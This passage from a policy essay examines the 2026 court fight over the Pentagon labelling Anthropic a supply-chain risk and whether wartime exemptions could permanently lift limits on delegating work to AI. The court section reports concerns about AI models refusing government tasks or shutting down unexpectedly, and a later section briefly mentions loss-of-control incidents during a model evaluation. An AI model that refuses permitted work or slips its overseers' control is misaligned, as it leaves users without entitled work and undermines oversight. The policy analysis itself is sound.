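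The wording of the 2018 law helped the government because the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, which doesn't require hostile intent. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depended on what the company did rather than why. They also had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the other statute.

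The different wording explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, whereas Katsas found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. The judges also viewed the technical risk differently. Katsas stressed what Anthropic could build into Claude, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Lin stressed that the department controlled which models it installed. She also noted that the refusals the government cited most often had involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

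Testing may not reveal every task that a model would refuse, so Katsas's concern has some basis. But nearly all developers of large models train them to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, the definition could cover most of the Pentagon's AI suppliers. Officials would still have to find that a particular supplier posed a security risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The split did not follow party lines exactly, since Trump had appointed both judges in the majority and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, had appointed Henderson. Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court, but they were right about only one of the two statutes.

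### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full appeals court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Anthropic also says Hegseth bypassed the law's notice rules. The majority had treated any procedural failings as harmless because following the procedure would not have changed his decision.

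Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports Anthropic's warning that American firms could now face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it creates uncertainty for contractors.

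On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet announced a decision.

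### How far the dispute reached civilian industry

The dispute concerned the military's use of Claude and did not release any civilian firm from any law. California employers gained no right to skip human review, and European companies gained no exemption from the AI Act. Hegseth never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not decide whether a government can compel an AI company to drop its terms or retrain a model.

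The government tried to extend its measures against Anthropic well beyond the military. Within a week of Trump's order, civilian agencies including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had cut off or suspended access to Claude. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have stopped Amazon and Google, both large defence contractors, from selling Anthropic the computing power it needed to operate. The government later conceded that no statute authorised such a broad ban, and Lin blocked both it and Trump's order to civilian agencies. The designation that survived in Washington covers only work for the Defense Department.

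The Iran war did not cause the dispute either. Officials had demanded "all lawful uses" months before the strikes, and Hegseth had made it general policy in January. The appeals court later cited the fighting as a reason not to interfere.

A supplier that wanted one set of terms for everyone might now loosen its limits for civilian customers too, but there is no clear evidence that any has done so. OpenAI, which announced a contract for classified military work the day after Hegseth's announcement, said that its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If those limits are as strong as OpenAI claims, the Pentagon is willing to accept some restrictions on delegation from a supplier. Endrias and Rozenshtein report a less reassuring reading of the published contract language, in which the limits depend on existing law and departmental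 policies that the government can change at any time.

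## Would a major war lift limits on AI delegation across the economy?

The argument that a military exemption would spread through the economy in wartime, and then stay, has four premises:

1. War makes workers scarce and speed valuable, so employers and officials want AI to do work that the limits reserve for people.
2. Governments extend the military's exemption to its suppliers and then to essential industries.
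3. Exempt firms reorganise around AI and stop employing and training people for the work.
4. When the war ends, returning the work to people costs more than firms or governments will pay, so the limits don't come back in practice.

Labour law has precedents for the scarcity of workers and the spread of exemptions. The reorganisation and the cost of reversing it are inferences, because no country has yet fought a long war with AI doing much of its civilian work. All four steps also have to happen. If each had a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a 24 per cent chance. Limits on delegation could still fail in other ways, with or without a war.

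### Scarce workers and the value of speed

Wars make labour scarce, but not always immediately. The First World War at first put many British women out of work. A government that let firms hand work to AI at that stage of a war would add to unemployment. A war of a few months might also end before labour became scarce.

The demand for speed can come before the war itself. In January 2026, weeks before the war with Iran, Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* describes a "wartime-speed" programme that includes removing bureaucratic barriers. Lokmat Times' *Must ensure America's military AI dominance so no adversary can exploit* (2026) reports that the programme was to extend from the front lines to the Pentagon's back offices. In the campaign that followed, Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and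 the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports, Central Command used Claude through Maven, a system made by the defence contractor Palantir.

Politicians and companies also cite rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate civilian AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this argument since 2022 and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to outrace China without "European-style regulations". If peacetime rivalry can prevent or repeal limits, there would be fewer left to lift when a war began, and it would be wrong to blame the war for their absence.

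Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that a long conflict can drain a fragile state of officials, which makes AI attractive for administration, intelligence and decision-making, though they call this the most speculative part of their paper. Delegation would then extend to government itself, which wartime factory rules never applied to. The pressure they describe also depends on safety measures reducing speed or capability, since there is little reason to drop a human check that causes no delay.

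### From the armed forces to essential industries

Exemptions have spread beyond war work before. Britain widened its exemptions from Crown contracts to work in "the national interest" in ten months, and New York extended its dispensations from war industry to essential civilian industries in about a year. In March 2026 American officials exempted the Gulf of Mexico's whole oil and gas programme from a species protection in one short meeting. But in 1917 British engineering workers stopped the government from extending dilution, the use of less skilled workers in skilled jobs, to private work, and New York still required each plant to apply for a dispensation.

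The EU's AI Act should resist this kind of spread better than the British test of 1915 did, because it exempts only systems with an exclusively military, defence or security purpose. Its weak point is the word "security". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) notes that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, argue that the term is so loosely defined that states can use it to bypass fundamental rights. Defence firms are already developing AI under the exemption, and Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* asks who decides where civilian AI ends and military use begins.

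*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, arguing that a country can't stop military AI without also stopping economic AI. That may be true of developing the technology, but a limit on delegation governs its use. The same model could help design a missile and recommend firing an employee, and a law could require human review of the firing alone. Enforcement would be harder, because an inspector would have to find out which task the system was doing. Sir Matthew White Ridley faced a similar problem in 1900, when he could not easily tell which orders a contractor was filling in overtime.

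In a major war, governments would probably lift limits on AI delegation for arms makers and their main suppliers. They might also lift them for essential industries if the war lasted long enough to cause shortages across the economy. An invaded country could move much faster, as Ukraine did when it relaxed labour law for every employer within three weeks of the invasion.

### How firms might reorganise

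Firms that adopt AI don't always remove people. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google, but engineers still approve it. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* cites an October 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which only 20 per cent of 321 customer-service leaders had cut staff while moving to AI.

A war could make it easier to replace workers with software. If the army takes a third of a firm's clerks, the firm can give their work to software without dismissing anyone, so it pays no redundancy money and faces no protest. Most of the people affected would be those the firm never hired or trained, and they wouldn't know what they had missed. This is an inference, but something similar happened under dilution, when engineering firms reorganised skilled jobs and trained fewer boys in the craft.

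### A worked example

Suppose a country has 100 million workers and, before a war, the law reserves all their work for people. The military does 4 per cent of the work. Its suppliers bring the total to 12 per cent, and essential industries bring it to 45 per cent. Once exempt, an employer hands 20 per cent of its remaining human work to AI each year. All these numbers are invented.

People do 80 per cent of the exempt work after one year, 64 per cent after two and 51.2 per cent after three, when AI does the other 48.8 per cent. Essential industries account for 45 per cent of the country's work, so if they are exempt, AI does about 22 per cent of all work after three years. The table repeats the calculation for narrower exemptions and for slower and faster adoption.

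| Who is exempt | Share of all work | AI's share of all work after three years, at 10% a year | At 20% a year | At 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military only | 4% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Military and suppliers | 12% | 3.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| These and essential industries | 45% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 29.6% |

The breadth of the exemption affects the amount of delegated work more here than the speed of adoption does. Extending the exemption to essential industries multiplies that work by 3.75, while tripling the adoption rate from 10 to 30 per cent multiplies it by about 2.4.

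Now suppose the war ends after three years and the government restores the limit for everyone. Each 1 per cent of the work needs a million people. Half of them can start again immediately, and the other half need a year's training. The country can train 2 million people at a time.

| Who was exempt (adoption at 20% a year) | Jobs to return to people | People who need training | Years to train them |
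|---|---|---|---|
| Military only | 2.0 million | 1.0 million | 1 |
| Military and suppliers | 5.9 million | 2.9 million | 2 |
| These and essential industries | 22.0 million | 11.0 million | 6 |

Under the broadest exemption, retraining takes twice as long as the war did. If half the instructors have also left, the country can train only a million people at a time, and retraining takes 11 years. If only a quarter of the returning workers need training, it takes three years.

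The government has to let AI keep doing the work until enough people can do it. The broadest exemption covers about 43 per cent of civilian work, which wouldn't be enough to nullify the limits on delegation, but the exemption could still nullify them by lasting for years after the war.

In practice, limits would reserve only some kinds of work for people, and firms might have delegated much of the rest before the war. The result also depends on how much skill people lose, which researchers have only begun to measure.

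### Evidence on lost skill

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can point out growths that a doctor might miss. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that across 1,443 such examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

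*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to this result: the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two other measures of detection showed no significant fall.

In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and found no loss of skill. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. None of these changes was statistically significant. Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but it wasn't clear that the gain lasted.

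The Norwegian study has a stronger design than the Polish one because it followed the same doctors throughout, but it included few doctors, and its margin of error doesn't rule out a modest decline. Doctors in both countries also kept examining patients themselves, so neither study can show what happens to people who stop doing a task for three years.

Experiments with learners are more worrying. Singh, Ghosh and Dai cite a study in which high-school students solved more problems with an AI tutor but, after losing it, scored lower than classmates who had never had one. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises Shen and Tamkin's experiment with 52 programmers. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, and they didn't save significant time. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they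 lost it, though how much they had reasoned for themselves mattered more than how often they had asked.

These experiments were short. Surveys cover more ordinary use but can't separate cause from effect. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cautions that surveys linking heavy AI use with weaker critical thinking do not establish a decline in skill.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes loss of skill from other harms and considers it the easiest to repair in principle, because people can resume the practice they gave up. People who never learned the work have no practice to resume. By inference, a short war might leave a country with workers who are out of practice, while a long one would leave it with several years' worth of trainees who never learned the work.

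### What it costs to bring people back

Many employers have already returned work from AI to people. In February 2026 the firm Careerminds surveyed 600 human-resources professionals who had made layoffs in the previous year. Among organisations with AI-led layoffs, 32.7 per cent had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6 per cent had rehired for more than half, according to HCAMag's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Nearly a third said that rehiring had cost more than the layoffs saved, according to The HR Digest's *A rehiring crisis has hit some businesses*.

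Other surveys give lower but substantial figures. Orgvue's *New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce* (2026) found that 32 per cent of organisations that had cut staff because AI promised savings later had to rehire. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers, and 32 per cent said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later refilled it. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that 40 per cent of those who had rehired cited knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace. Orgvue and Robert Half sell services to employers planning their workforce, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

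The named cases are smaller. *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* (Thubron) describes how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia laid off more than 40 customer-service staff, then reversed the cuts when its voice bot performed poorly and calls increased. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after its AI quality-control tools disappointed. Much of what these engineers knew had never been written down, so it was missing from the tools' training data. Ford has not said that all of them had lost their jobs to AI.

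These employers thought it was worth paying to bring people back because AI had done the work badly. None of them returned work that AI was doing well, which a restored limit would require firms to do. They were also hiring soon after the cuts, while other firms still employed people with the same skills. Those people would be harder to find after a three-year exemption across 45 per cent of the economy.

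*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers the related problem of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse. Delegation seems to belong in the "difficult" category, because a country could retrain people if it was willing to pay for the training and accept lower output in the meantime.

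### Why hours were easier to restore

H. M. Vernon found that some munitions workers produced more in a shorter week, which gave the ministry responsible for shells a reason to restore a limit on hours. An exemption from limits on AI delegation, by contrast, might raise output for as long as it lasted. The officials responsible for production would then want to keep the exemption, and a labour ministry would have to argue for restoring the limits even though output would fall.

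Singh, Ghosh and Dai model this trade-off. In their model, AI does a task better than the worker but sometimes fails, and the worker then has to take over. Keeping the worker involved lowers output now but preserves the worker's skill for later. Without competition for workers, a firm's only reason to keep the worker involved is the chance that AI will fail.

That reason can be weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI completes 90 units of work on a normal day but fails on 5 days in 100. On those 5 days, a practised worker completes 60 units a day without it. The firm then produces 8,850 units in 100 days. If the worker's skill halves, the firm loses 30 units on each day the AI fails, or 150 in all, which is less than 2 per cent of output. A manager might never notice, although the worker could no longer do the job without help.

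Shorter hours were also logistically simple to restore. A factory could post a new timetable, and the same people who had worked 70 hours could work 60 the next week. Yet British state arms factories took almost three years after Dunkirk to get their hours under control. Taking work back from AI is harder, because an employer has to find and train people, and often rebuild the process around them, while the existing system is still running.

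Another difference is that someone on a 70-hour week could stay away, slow down or strike, while a person replaced by software has no work to withhold.

British unions obtained a written pledge in 1915 because ministers needed their cooperation immediately. It is unclear who would hold such a pledge for work delegated to AI. A union might negotiate one at the start of a war, but it would lose members as firms replaced them with AI. Medical and legal associations could hold one for their own professions. Young people who would have entered an occupation have no organisation to bargain for them.

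Legislators could give the claim to a public body with its own budget and the right to sue. That would settle who holds the pledge, but it would not provide leverage. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people because they need them, a government that needed fewer workers would feel less pressure to honour the pledge. People who wanted a pledge would do better to get it before firms reorganised.

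### The case against

A major war could reduce civilian use of AI. Governments in both world wars took control of scarce materials while they relaxed labour rules, and advanced chips and electricity would be obvious candidates for rationing. Officials might reserve computing capacity for the armed forces, license capable models and ban foreign ones, which could prevent businesses from reorganising around AI. An attack on chip factories or data centres would also limit civilian use. This is one reason to take seriously the objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress.

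Commanders and officials may also distrust AI more when mistakes can lose a war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang acknowledge that conflict could make leaders prefer slower deployment of reliable systems. They also point to several recent loss-of-control incidents, including one during a model evaluation, which OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face announced in July 2026. An enemy would have good reason to look for such weaknesses. The dispute over Anthropic, in which two courts reached opposite results under different statutes, shows that a government may reject a system because it fears the system won't obey. In that case, though, officials looked for other AI suppliers rather than return the work to people.

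When AI systems are unreliable, firms have their own reason to keep skilled staff, even if no law requires it. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai's model, a firm may involve people most when AI usually works but occasionally fails, because they need to stay ready for the failures. A system that never fails removes that need, so this check on delegation is strongest while the technology is immature. Many of the employers who rehired staff had judged systems from 2025 or earlier, and they may have less reason to regret relying on newer ones.

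Returning soldiers would create strong pressure to restore the limits. Parliament passed the Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act in 1919, nine months after the armistice, when men were returning to jobs that others had held. Few elected governments would want to tell veterans that software had taken their jobs. They might offer veterans pensions or other work instead of restoring the limits, but by then the war would no longer justify the exemption.

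If a rule has no emergency clause, perhaps because people feared that an exemption would spread, officials may simply break it. White Ridley relaxed the hours rules for army contractors during the South African War although he had no legal power to do so, and Governor Lehman started New York's dispensations before the legislature had approved them. Courts and legislators can enforce the conditions in an emergency clause, but after an outright breach everyone is left to argue about whether it was necessary.

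States may also reject an international limit that has no exemption for war. *The Tragedy of Productivity* claims that pre-war talks on governing drones proved irrelevant once Russia and Ukraine were competing to deploy them. Barnett argues that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible and could increase the pressure to build more advanced systems. Governments would have to agree on any treaty terms for wartime before the fighting starts, when they know least about what they will want to do.

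Rationing and distrust would restrain AI delegation mostly during the war, and demobilisation would do so mostly afterwards. Together they make it unlikely that limits would be lifted permanently across the whole economy. Limits would be more likely to stay lifted in occupations where AI had worked well, if the war lasted for years and few veterans wanted those jobs back.

### Five safeguards and what they would cost

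**Dispensation by application** is a safeguard that would require a firm to name the work it wanted to delegate and show why people couldn't do it. New York used this method for its limits on working hours. The state usually granted a provisional dispensation within a week, and its officials learned how many plants and workers were exempt.

Deciding dispensations individually takes time and staff, both of which are scarce in a war. An insurance office may be able to wait a week for a decision, but a hospital could not after an air raid. Provisional permission for a few weeks would help with urgent cases. Small firms would struggle with the paperwork more than large ones. Officials could also approve every application, as the White House nearly did with air pollution exemptions in 2025, or use AI to process them, which would be another delegation to supervise. Individual decisions would probably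 be unworkable in the first weeks of an invasion, so a law might need to lift the limits for everyone at first, then require individual dispensations after a month or two.

A fixed expiry date works best if it arrives before people have lost their skills or moved away. In the worked example, if the exemption included essential industries, about 5 per cent of all work would be delegated to AI after six months and 22 per cent after three years. A government could reverse the smaller change much more easily.

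If wartime exemptions expired often, firms would be discouraged from investing in systems they might soon have to switch off, and that could reduce wartime output. Legislators would also have to vote on renewals during a crisis, and might miss one. The American Defense Production Act lapsed through much of the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, and Congress has since renewed it in bills about other matters. Expiry dates are also a weaker check on AI delegation than they were on the suspension of limits on working hours, because a firm with no staff left to take over will ask for another extension, and officials will hesitate to shut the firm down. Requiring a firm to show, before each renewal, that it still has people able to do the work could make the end date credible.

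Employers in 1915 had to record each change from pre-war practice. A similar public record for AI could list the task, the system, how many people used to do the task and which checks remained. Keeping it would be a small burden compared with the other safeguards, and it would let legislators see whether an exemption was spreading.

If the list were published in wartime, an enemy could learn which factories depended on which system. Employers could instead file the details with an independent body, which would publish totals during the war and the full record afterwards. The record would miss much of what workers knew, as Ford's experience suggests, so nobody should rely on it as a training manual.

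New York did not let employers use its 1951 dispensing power for children under 16. A limit on AI delegation could likewise include a short list of requirements that no official can waive, such as a person's ability to stop a system, or a human decision before the state imprisons someone. A short list is more likely to survive, because officials will break a rule that seems absurd in an emergency.

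This safeguard could do the most harm. A ban on AI replacing a doctor's judgment could leave patients untreated if casualties far outnumbered doctors. A rule that a person must approve each shot could make an air-defence system too slow when it has only seconds to respond. Requiring a person to supervise and be able to intervene would do less harm than requiring approval of every decision, but it would also protect less. Legislators would have to either accept that even a well-chosen protection might lead to deaths in some cases or leave it off the list.

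**Retained human capacity** is the only one of the five that directly preserves the means of returning work to people. Singh, Ghosh and Dai describe practical methods, including AI-free settings, a minimum number of cases done without AI and a rule that workers commit to a judgment before they see the system's answer. The oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI. The logic-puzzle experiment gives these methods some support.

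Suppose AI completes 90 units where a person completes 60, and a firm must reserve a tenth of the work for people. Its output falls from 90 units to 87, about 3 per cent. It also has to keep staff whom the army or another factory may need. A government might reasonably suspend the requirement in a desperate month, but if it did so for years it would lose the trainees who were supposed to replace older workers.

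Firms may not pay for this unprompted, because workers can take the skill to a competitor, so an employer doesn't receive the full benefit. Competition for workers could make some firms invest more, especially in people who are already skilled, but a wartime government that restricted job changes would weaken that incentive. The government could require reserved work as a condition of each dispensation, or pay for it from the defence budget. In a survey by the Adecco Group and LHH, which the World Economic Forum (2026) summarises, 73 per cent of human-resources leaders whose organisations track rehiring costs said that firing and rehiring was more expensive than redeployment, which suggests that keeping people may sometimes be cheaper than it looks.

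There is also a military case for paying. The earlier calculation assumed that AI failed on five ordinary days in a hundred. An enemy who could disable a data centre or cut a cable would choose when it failed, and would probably disrupt many firms at once. People who could still run a power grid, a port or a hospital without AI would then be worth far more than their peacetime output suggests.
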